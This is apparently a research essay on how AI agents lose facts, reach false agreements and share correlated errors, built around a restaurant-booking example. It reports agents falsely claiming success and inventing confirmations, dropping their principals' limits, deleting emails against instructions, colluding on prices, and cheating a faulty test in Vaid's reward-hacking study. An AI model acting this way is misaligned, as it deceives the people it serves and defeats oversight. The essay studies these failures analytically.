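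When two agents exchange 30 messages, each normally keeps the transcript, so the chat differs from a chain of 30 hand-offs. If message 12 leaves out the allergy, the writer of message 13 can still see the original statement and mention it again. The independence assumption therefore fails, and the final booking may depend on one or two careful readings. The facts may also be lost together. If all five are in one paragraph, and agents copy or omit that paragraph as a whole, the chance that all five survive is 0.55.

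In real hand-offs, the next reader can't see the source. A note about Ana's allergy might pass from her to her agent, then to the restaurant's agent, the table diary and the kitchen's list. If each hand-off has a 98% chance of preserving a fact, one fact has a 92% chance of surviving all four. With five facts, there is about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one.

The summaries in Salle and colleagues' experiments are also hand-offs, so they provide a rough check on the model. About 69% of the rules survived the first summary. If every later summary had lost the same share, under 3% would have been left after ten, but 36% were. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between AI models. The rules that survive the first summary may also be the ones a model is more likely to keep.

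*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested relays by having models translate text repeatedly between languages. The distortion grew with longer chains and with more languages or models. Making the output less random and the instructions stricter reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested a relay that was closer to agents handing over work. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and passed through six hand-offs. Each model received only the previous message and was told to pass on everything. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats, and most of its losses occurred when it first rewrote the brief. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 61% to 82%.

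A capable model can evidently copy facts accurately when it is trying to, even if it has other work to do. Asking DeepSeek to analyse each brief before passing it on made no measurable difference to accuracy. Models do much worse when they also have to change the material. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

Agents can also lose facts when they edit a document repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, or about 1.4% per interaction, although the damage came in occasional severe errors. An agent that keeps rewriting a draft booking could therefore preserve the correct date through many edits and then change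 it.

### When the counterpart helps the mistake along

Suppose Ana's agent shortens her request to "one guest can't have nuts". The restaurant's agent takes this to mean no nuts on the plate and says it will leave the walnuts off the salad. Ana's agent asks whether the kitchen can do the same for dessert, and the restaurant's agent agrees to serve the brownie without the praline.

Both replies are relevant and polite, and by the usual signs of grounding, each shows that its sender understood the previous message. But the conversation now has several messages about removing nuts from dishes and only one about the guest. The agents have settled the salad and the dessert without asking whether the kitchen can avoid traces, which could matter most to someone with an allergy. If Ana's agent reports that "the kitchen will leave out the nuts", it will be accurately reporting what the restaurant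 said. A restaurant that refused all substitutions might have been safer, because Ana's agent would have had to explain why it was asking.

Each helpful answer here gives both agents more reason to believe the wrong version and adds to the work of correcting it, whereas each step in a relay is another chance to lose the fact. If Ana's agent had explained the allergy after the first reply, only the salad would have needed changing. By the end, the agents may have to choose a new menu or find another restaurant.

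To test whether one error damages other facts, Zeng changed a name halfway along some of the weaker model's chains. The wrong name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format, but Zeng detected no harm to the other eleven facts. This is reassuring only for isolated facts because, as Zeng acknowledges, nothing else in the brief depended on the name. The allergy, however, can affect the menu, the kitchen's preparations and even the choice of restaurant.

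None of these experiments measured how often a misunderstanding grows this way between agents acting for different people. Laban and colleagues' simulated user comes closest, since it kept supplying true details while the model built on a false assumption, but it didn't base its decisions on the model's answers. Two agents that rely on each other's answers could go wrong faster, or one could notice that the other's answers no longer fit.

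### Limits that change and records that lose their source

The closest evidence from agents with separate files and principals comes from the study of more than 2,500 runs. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that when an agent handed part of a task to another, it often dropped, narrowed or broadened its principal's limits, such as price ceilings, caps on renewal prices and requirements for approval. This led to actions that nobody had authorised. The study doesn't measure how often this happened. A limit could be lost if, for example, Ana's agent told a separate payments agent to "pay the restaurant's deposit", which is accurate but leaves out the price ceiling.

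A limit can also get lost when the agent that holds it never passes it on. In one customer-records task, a coordinating agent asked a legal specialist whether there was a decision on a proposed discount. The specialist replied that it was approved with conditions, including price protection for at most 12 months and a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never sent these terms to the agent in charge of the customer record, so the final record lacked them. A larger context would have made no difference, because the coordinator already had the right answer.

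Other records lost their source, so nobody could trace an action back to the instruction that authorised it. Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe a contract negotiation in which a specialist reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval where it should have been. Agents sometimes acted on expired approvals too. Suppose an entry in the restaurant's diary reads "deposit £15, approved". Without a source, the owner can't tell whether a manager approved the deposit, whether the approval was for another Friday, or whether an agent made it up.

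One legal agent did this properly. In its filing, it named the two colleagues who had supplied the documents it lacked and said which documents came from them, so a person who doubted the filing would have known whom to ask.

### Restating the terms

The obvious remedy is to repeat the important facts. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on four of their tasks, with these average scores:

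| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, as originally written | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces, with no repetition | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end worked better, but the researchers call it unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message in a chat will be the last. This objection is weaker for a booking, because the harness can detect when an agent is about to write to the diary or make a payment, and can restate Ana's terms just beforehand.

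In Tack and colleagues' retest, restatement also raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75% on database questions where the task changed, compared with 80% for a single full instruction. However, the researchers supplied a correct statement of what the user wanted. An agent that has come to believe that Ana merely dislikes nuts will restate that mistake as fact.

Even a correct reminder may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction not to act just after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In at least one session, the summary had described the task as deleting emails, so a reminder would have conflicted with it. Restating a private limit in the conversation also reveals it to the other agent. Ana's agent can repeat the allergy to the restaurant, but it should repeat the £20 limit only to itself.

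### Fixed fields for constraints

A harness can instead store the limits separately, where a summary can't remove them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, models chose the one that followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, little better than guessing.

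When two agents talk, unlike in a chat with a person, the other agent's messages often appear where the user's would be. A tool that uses this method to collect instructions from "the user" could therefore copy the restaurant's demand for £25 into the list of Ana's wishes. The tool should read only Ana's messages and label each entry with its source.

Each field also needs a label that makes clear what the value means. "Deposit: £20" could be an offer, a price or a maximum, while "maximum deposit per head: £20, do not disclose" makes mistakes less likely.

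In Zeng's relay, the small model lost about 20% of the facts when it first put the brief into named fields, but only about five percentage points more over the next five hand-offs. Ordinary prose, with an instruction to copy every name and number exactly, lost far fewer facts at first and more in later hand-offs, but still kept slightly more at the end. The fields also preserved mistakes: a wrong name survived in 97% of the chains that used them. A capable model should therefore fill in the fields once, from Ana's own words, and somebody or something should check them before they are passed on.

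### Starting again from a checked summary

Sometimes it is best to abandon a muddled conversation. Laban and colleagues' figures give some idea of how much this might help. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the user repeated every piece of information at the end of a long conversation, but 90.9 when it got the pieces in one list with no conversation before it. The information was the same, so the model's earlier guesses, which were still in the context, probably caused most of the 14-point difference. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* likewise reports that consolidating the conversation fully recovered the lost performance with some retrieval methods.

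The new start depends on the quality of its summary, and saving the old conversation doesn't make the summary reliable. An agent that doesn't know a fact is missing has no particular reason to look for it. Salle and colleagues stored the full history in a file that the agent could consult after compaction. On a test of reproducing research papers, this made little difference to the two models with the largest contexts, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

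*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a safer design for agents that operate computers. The harness never summarises the original request or the last few steps. The summary of everything else lists constraints, decisions and open questions separately, and keeps references to its sources so that they can be inspected.

The harness could keep Ana's original message unchanged and compare the summary with it before the booking goes through. This would show that "prefers no nuts" doesn't match "nut allergy" and that the £20 ceiling is missing. Her message doesn't show what the restaurant promised, though. If the summary includes a promise that the kitchen can avoid traces of nuts, the harness has to find the message in which the restaurant's agent made it. If there isn't one, Ana's agent still has to ask the restaurant.

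## Agreements that were never reached

Even if both agents remember the nut allergy and the £20 limit, they can still report a booking that doesn't exist. Two agents have a real agreement only if it meets four conditions:

1. Both agents mean the same terms.
2. Both have accepted those terms.
3. Both had authority from their principals to accept them.
4. Both sides' records show those terms.

Ana's booking can fail any one of these while her agent tells her "You're booked" and the restaurant's agent logs a confirmed table:

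| Condition | What the agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same terms | The restaurant's agent asks for "a £15 deposit" and Ana's agent agrees | Ana expects to pay £15 for the table, and the restaurant expects £15 a head, or £90 |
| Acceptance by both | Ana's agent takes the table "as long as the kitchen can avoid traces of nuts", and the restaurant's agent replies "Lovely, see you Friday!" | Ana believes the kitchen has made a promise, and the restaurant believes it has an ordinary booking |
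| Authority on both sides | The restaurant's agent promises a nut-free menu, which only the chef may do | The chef learns of the promise on Friday evening |
| Matching records | Both agents accept 7.30, but the restaurant's agent writes 8.30 in the diary | Six people arrive an hour before their table is free |

A false agreement is a deal that both agents report even though they didn't accept the same terms, or at least one of them lacked the authority to accept them. The misunderstandings over the deposit, the traces and the menu are all false agreements. The 8.30 booking is a real agreement that one agent recorded wrongly, but it does similar harm because the waiters go by the diary. The promise of a nut-free menu is less clear-cut because the law often protects a customer who reasonably relied on what a business's agent seemed to have permission to promise. The owner may therefore have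 to answer for the promise, but Ana's friend still won't get the meal if the kitchen can't cook it.

### Bad deals, broken deals and lies

A bad agreement can meet all four conditions. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), pairs of models negotiated catering contracts 162 times and reached agreement 159 times, but about 15% of the deals left an agent worse off. In one software negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a seller's agent accepted the buyer's first offer of $17,400 because it was above the $16,000 minimum, although the agent's files listed another term that would have earned the seller more.

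Agents sometimes reach an agreement and then one of them breaks it. An agent in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) told its partner that it would concentrate on buying fibre, then submitted an order heavy in silicon without renegotiating. Something similar happened when Chugh and colleagues added a stalling agent, which kept making excuses, to their staff meetings. When all the agents used GPT-5.4, the professor's agent often booked the meeting with the available assistants, then cancelled it after the stalling agent objected. Nobody had told the professor's agent who was allowed to postpone the meeting. In the successful runs, it kept the booking and let the professor decide whether to postpone.

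One side can also get a real agreement by lying. If the restaurant's agent claims to have one table left when it has ten, and Ana's agent takes it, Ana does have a table, though she might have got it on better terms. A false agreement can arise between two honest agents if they mean different things by "a £15 deposit", and penalties for dishonesty would not prevent that.

### How both agents come to report a deal

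The simplest cause is a vague acceptance. "That works" is a good answer to one clear proposal, but if the restaurant's agent has offered a table at 7.30 with a deposit or at 9 without one, it could mean either.

Software that reads free text can also misjudge whether agents have agreed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 negotiations held in ordinary language with a small Llama model, in which a program counted a deal only if the word "ACCEPT" stood on its own line. The program recorded three failures, but in at least two of them the agents had reached an agreement. One agent had written that a split of 60 and 40 units "is the agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word, and another had put the word at the end of a sentence. A program with a looser rule might make the opposite error and count "I can't accept more than £10" as a yes.

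Agents also tend to declare tasks finished when they aren't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and gives the example of an airline's agent that announces a changed reservation and a $686 refund when the database shows neither. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. The rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. Easier tasks had higher rates because agents claimed to be done after only a brief look around.

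An agent's false report of success creates a false agreement when the other side's agent relies on it. If the restaurant's agent writes "You're all booked" without entering the booking in the diary, Ana's agent will probably pass this on without checking. The specialist that reported "Approved and filed" when its lead could find no approval made the same kind of claim within its own team. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents in the contract negotiations often claimed filings they had not made, and some declared success before they had finished filing.

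An agent that makes a false report may also create records that seem to confirm it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking a tour clicked the "Pay" button and claimed to see a message confirming the payment, though none had appeared. After another click, the browser still showed the payment page, but the agent said it could see the reservation details. It used them to create calendar events, so anyone who checked the calendar would have found the tour there.

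Finally, messages can cross. Suppose Ana's agent wants 7.30 and the restaurant's agent has offered 9. Both give way at once. Ana's agent writes "9 is fine" just as the restaurant's agent writes "We can do 7.30 after all." Both messages are clear, but each agent records the time the other has just accepted, so Ana's agent puts 7.30 in her calendar and the restaurant's agent puts 9 in the diary.

Messages also crossed in the group chats tested by Chugh and colleagues, who suggest a harness that runs the model only after the parties have settled whose turn it is. Numbering the offers would also help, since "I accept offer 3" can't later be mistaken for accepting offer 4.

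### Why another confirmation doesn't settle it

Suppose Ana won't set out unless she is certain the restaurant is holding her table, and the restaurant won't hold it unless it is certain she is coming. Her agent sends a confirmation but can't tell whether it arrived, so the restaurant's agent acknowledges it. Now the restaurant's agent can't tell whether the acknowledgment arrived, so it needs an answer too.

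This is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they will win, and if only one attacks he will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough, even on a night when every message gets through:

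1. If no message arrives, the second general doesn't know about the plan, so there is no joint attack.
2. Now suppose that k messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack as well, whether or not he receives that message.
4. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption, so k + 1 messages are too few as well.

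The generals lack common knowledge. Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ" and E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact φ is common knowledge when all of these hold:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Halpern and Moses proved that if a protocol ensures that two generals only attack together, any attack must be common knowledge when it happens. They also proved that when messages can go missing, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many. So if a protocol never lets one general attack alone, the generals never attack.

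Reliable delivery doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a case where every message from Alice reaches Bob within a time ε, but he can't tell when she sent it. Alice has to wait ε to be sure that Bob has the message. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another ε, so they never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond.

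This theorem does not explain most false agreements. It applies to parties that insist on certainty before they act, and it assumes that they understand every message they receive. The agents received every message but still misunderstood each other about the deposit. The theorem does show why a fifth confirmation helps so little. The confirmation adds another level of knowledge that neither Ana nor the restaurant needs, and it does not clarify what "£15" means.

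### How commerce manages without certainty

People book restaurant tables every day, so commerce must be possible with something weaker than common knowledge. It mostly relies on a shared record, a deadline and a default rule for what happens if no message arrives.

A shared record helps because both sides can see the same thing. Halpern and Moses note that when several processors base their knowledge on one common memory, all the levels of knowledge become equivalent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a practical version at Microsoft in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where customers' agents order food from restaurants' agents. A restaurant's agent sends a proposal that lists the items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that includes the proposal's ID, which ties the acceptance to those terms, so just replying "that works" doesn't complete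 a purchase.

The record also shows when an acceptance is missing. The researchers examined seven trials with a weaker model, Qwen3-14b, and found that it sometimes stopped before completing a payment. Someone who read only the chat might have thought the customer had ordered, but the market would have recorded no payment for the proposal. The design does less to prevent bad agreements. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

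Deadlines work because both sides can read a clock. If Alice writes the sending time in her message, and she and Bob share a clock, they reach common knowledge once ε has passed. Fagin and colleagues show that this depends on the shared clock, which lets Alice and Bob change what they know at the same moment. A shared clock doesn't help if the message never arrives, so the parties also need a default for that case.

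The restaurant's agent could combine these in one message: "Offer 3: Friday 11 December, 7.30, six people, £15 a head, £90 in total. We will hold the table until 6 this evening and release it if the deposit has not arrived." If Ana's agent pays at 5.50 and the receipt goes missing, her agent can look up offer 3 instead of asking for another confirmation. If it never pays, both agents can treat the table as free again after 6.

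Fagin and colleagues give two reasons why people manage to agree in practice. We can often treat events a few milliseconds apart as simultaneous, and many tasks don't require the parties to act simultaneously. For example, Ana and the restaurant need to have the same booking by Friday evening, but it doesn't matter which of them learned of it first.

They can also accept a small risk. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. If Ana's agent sends the same acceptance three times, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.01³, or one in a million. The real risk is higher, because a restaurant whose server is down will miss all three. But restaurants already cope with customers who book and don't turn up, largely by taking deposits.

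### How well agents agree in experiments

The contract negotiations run by Shekkizhar and colleagues come closest to ordinary business. Each side had private prices and filed its own copy of the contract. Of 180 runs, 175 ended in a valid agreement, so these agents could usually produce matching contracts. In 73 of those, the parties missed a jointly better deal but still reached a real agreement. We can't calculate a rate of false agreement from the other five runs, because the agents may have failed to reach a deal and said so.

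Teams of four agents passed fewer contract checks than teams of two, whichever models were buying and selling. An extra hand-off on each side may have given the agents more chances to lose or misreport something, although the researchers call the comparison descriptive.

In other families of scenarios, agents sometimes filed contradictory records. In one security incident, the lead's agent recorded a fault at a content delivery network, while the forensic agent recorded the misuse of a stolen access token. In a software release, the security agent filed "block" and the release agent filed "ship". The release agent had also refused to say whether the release contained a malicious package. Neither case was a false agreement, because one agent was following private instructions to cover something up and the other had noticed the conflict. But both cases show that software can accept two contradictory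 records if it checks each one separately.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether a group of agents could agree on a number when none of them had anything to gain from a particular result. Each agent received a random starting number between 0 and 50, and the group was asked to settle on one of those numbers. In each round, every agent announced a number with a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded only if all the honest agents ended with the same number and that number was one of their starting numbers.

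The groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 games without saboteurs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding a single real saboteur to a group of eight honest agents made the success rate collapse.

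Most of the failed games ran out of time, and few ended with the agents wrongly believing that they had agreed, so false agreement was less common than these figures suggest. After a timeout, everyone at least knows that there is no deal. Both models were also small by current standards, and each agent received only a short summary of the previous round.

A follow-up, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), wrapped the models in established algorithms that filter the other agents' proposals. This restored agreement in groups where every agent could communicate with every other, which suggests that the harness can handle some of the mechanics of agreement better than the model can. But the method suits numbers that no one has a stake in. Discarding extreme values wouldn't settle whether Ana and the chef mean the same thing by "nut-free".

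Rates of agreement depend heavily on the setting. The catering negotiations nearly always ended in a deal. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) found that models using their built-in reasoning reached no agreement in any of 135 simulated negotiations, although scripted agents showed that a deal was possible. None of these studies measures how often both agents report a deal they haven't reached.

### Trials with real goods, and products on sale

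Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agreements made by agents using real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would like to buy and sell, and an agent traded on behalf of each of them on the company's Slack. The agents haggled in ordinary language without a set protocol, and nobody approved the deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

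Anthropic's account describes no deal that collapsed because the two sides had different terms in mind. The design probably helped, because the software gave the agents turns to post, which made messages less likely to cross, and the agents wrote up and confirmed each deal. The participants were also colleagues with little reason to quarrel over a $12 item. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, with almost 600 further deals, but nobody exchanged those goods, so a disagreement about terms could have gone unnoticed.

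Some of the deals were still odd. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agreement was genuine but probably a bad one. Another agent arranged a day out with a colleague's dog and explained its slow replies by claiming to have been busy "moving into my new place". The agent had invented the home, but the day out didn't depend on it and went ahead. If the agent had invented a garden for the dog to run in, the owner might have agreed to something that didn't exist. Anthropic calls these inventions a risk for real use without further safeguards.

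There are few documented cases of false agreement between agents in commercial products. The nearest evidence concerns single agents that misreport their work to their own users. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of failures, counted 679 reports, or 10.3%, in which an agent misdescribed its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting that it had changed it. A false agreement between two companies' agents is harder to discover, because each company usually has only its own record. Even if it is discovered, it may look like an ordinary mix-up, such as a restaurant losing a booking.

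### Comparing the records line by line

Reconciliation means comparing the two sides' records item by item before either takes effect. If several things had gone wrong with Ana's booking at once, the comparison might look like this:

| Item | Ana's agent | Restaurant's agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday 11 December 2026 | Friday 11 December 2026 | Match |
| Time | 7.30 pm | 8.30 pm | Mismatch |
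| Guests | 6 | 6 | Match |
| Deposit | £15 in total | £15 a head, £90 in total | Mismatch |
| Allergy | One guest, nuts; kitchen will avoid traces | One guest, no nuts | Mismatch |
| Who approved the allergy promise | Restaurant's chef | Blank | Incomplete |

The agents now have to settle four lines before anyone can rely on the booking. They should compare the entries they are about to file, because a message that says "all matches here" doesn't show that the entries match. They should also keep private notes, such as Ana's £20 limit, out of the table. Confirming terms can expose private information, as when the seller's agent revealed its lowest price while confirming the terms of a lease.

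Using software to compare two records is safer than asking a model whether they agree. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw this work when one agent handed over a trained AI model for release. An automatic test, which ran without any agent having to suspect a problem, compared the model's output with the expected output, found a difference of 13.77 and rejected the model. The release went ahead only after the agents had tried again and brought the difference to zero.

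The software can detect a misunderstanding only if the fields are precise enough. If both records say only "Deposit: £15", they match, and the misunderstanding goes undetected. Ana's condition about traces needs its own field, or the software can't compare it. Authority is even harder to check, because although a blank field shows that nobody has named an approver, an agent could enter the chef's name without asking him.

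Two matching records can also both be wrong, like the two that gave "Friday 12 December". A calendar would reveal that mistake, but if both records give the 11th and Ana meant the 18th, somebody has to check her request. Even if each agent works out its own entry instead of copying the other's, a match is weaker evidence than it seems when both run on the same model, because they may misread the request in the same way.

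## When both agents run on the same model

Suppose Ana wants to book a dinner for 4 May and writes the date as "04/05". Her agent sends it in that form to the restaurant's agent, and each agent converts the date for its own record. If both use the American order, both records show 5 April, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. The restaurant holds a table on 5 April, and Ana's party arrives on 4 May to find no booking. If only one agent uses the American order, the records show different dates. Comparing them then reveals the mistake, and somebody can ask Ana which date she meant.

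Errors are correlated when two agents make them together more often than they would by chance. One cause is a shared model, since two copies are likely to assume the same date order. Different models can also make the same errors if they were trained on similar data. An agent can also copy an error or a habit from another. If the restaurant's agent writes "5 April, lovely", Ana's agent may adopt that date even though it had read the request correctly. Changing one agent's model may help when the cause is a shared model, but it helps less when the cause is similar training data and may not prevent copying at all.

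### The chance that both agents miss an error

Let e be the chance that an agent misses an error, and ρ the correlation between the two agents' misses. If ρ is 0, the misses are independent, and if ρ is 1, the agents always miss the same errors. When both agents have the same miss rate,

P(both miss) = e² + ρe(1 − e).

The first term, e², is the chance that two independent agents both miss. The rest is the covariance, which measures how much more often they miss together than independent agents would. With a miss rate of 10%, the formula gives:

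| Correlation ρ | Both agents miss the error | If one misses it, the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

An independent counterpart would catch nine in ten of the errors that Ana's agent misses. If the two agents' errors had a correlation of 0.6, an equally accurate counterpart would catch only about one in three.

Two agents can also both be wrong without agreeing. The date "04/05" has only one wrong reading, so if both agents misread it, their records match. If they both misread a long price list, they might enter different wrong totals, and comparing the totals would reveal the error. So it matters how often models make the same mistake.

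### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because two people would also tend to choose the same wrong option if it was tempting.

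Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. For one Google model and one from the company Writer, their answers matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

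Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the level expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and a score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than that. The observed agreement also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

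Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A restaurant's agent might be quicker to accept a claim from an agent that runs on a similar model, though grading exam answers is very different from negotiating a deposit, so the result may not carry over.

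Newer models still share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors were independent. A standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), converts k judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges. By that formula, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and two agents with the same average correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4.

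Two other studies compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, did this with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 open models and judged from their internal activity whether each accepted a statement as true. The last two columns apply the formula to their correlations, again with a miss rate of 10%:

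| Test | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4.2% | 3.3% |

So choosing a model from a different family lowers the chance of a joint miss by less than one percentage point. Gorbett and colleagues also counted shared errors directly. With one way of reading the models' activity, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they were from the same family and 8.9% when they weren't. With another, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they are from the same family.

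These comparisons are between related models, and two copies of one model should be more alike. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models roughly estimated quantities. Answers from copies of the same model varied around that model's average, and one copy's deviation from the average was practically unrelated to another's. But if the average was wrong, all the copies shared that error. A second copy therefore helps with random slips, but not with a habit such as always putting the month first in dates.

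How similarly two models respond also depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors that Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.74, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90 with each other. Two models that are nearly independent on one kind of question may therefore make similar errors on another. Nobody has published such figures for restaurant bookings.

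Chen gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17. Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. When Chen posed a set of science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7%. Agents mostly write free text, so that figure may be more relevant to them.

### Small habits in many copies

A habit that is harmless in one agent can cause trouble when many agents share it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls agents "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would do different things. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

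That mistake is easy to fix. A worse failure occurred in another experiment, where agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking often is reasonable for one agent, but when they all do it, hardly any jobs get through.

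Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a market where each sold the same product and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. If every restaurant near Ana used such an agent, she might find the same £20 deposit everywhere and gain little from shopping around. The shared model may not be the cause of the matching prices, because agents running on different models could also watch a public list.

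Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. Anthropic's agents had nearly identical instructions, while Ana's agent and the restaurant's have different documents and goals. But those differences may not affect how the two agents read "04/05", because a deposit policy doesn't indicate which number is the month.

### Errors and habits that pass between agents

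Agents that would behave differently alone can still influence one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in groups tended to settle on what everyone already knew, and either kept their own facts to themselves or didn't press them.

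In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

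Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. All the agents in this comparison ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a tendency built into the model can't explain the difference.

When an AI reviewer checked the work, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals that cheating is allowed, and that any cheat an agent can see also shows it how to cheat. Knowing how must have been useful here, because honest code could not pass.

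Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. By the fourth round after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In the team experiments, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

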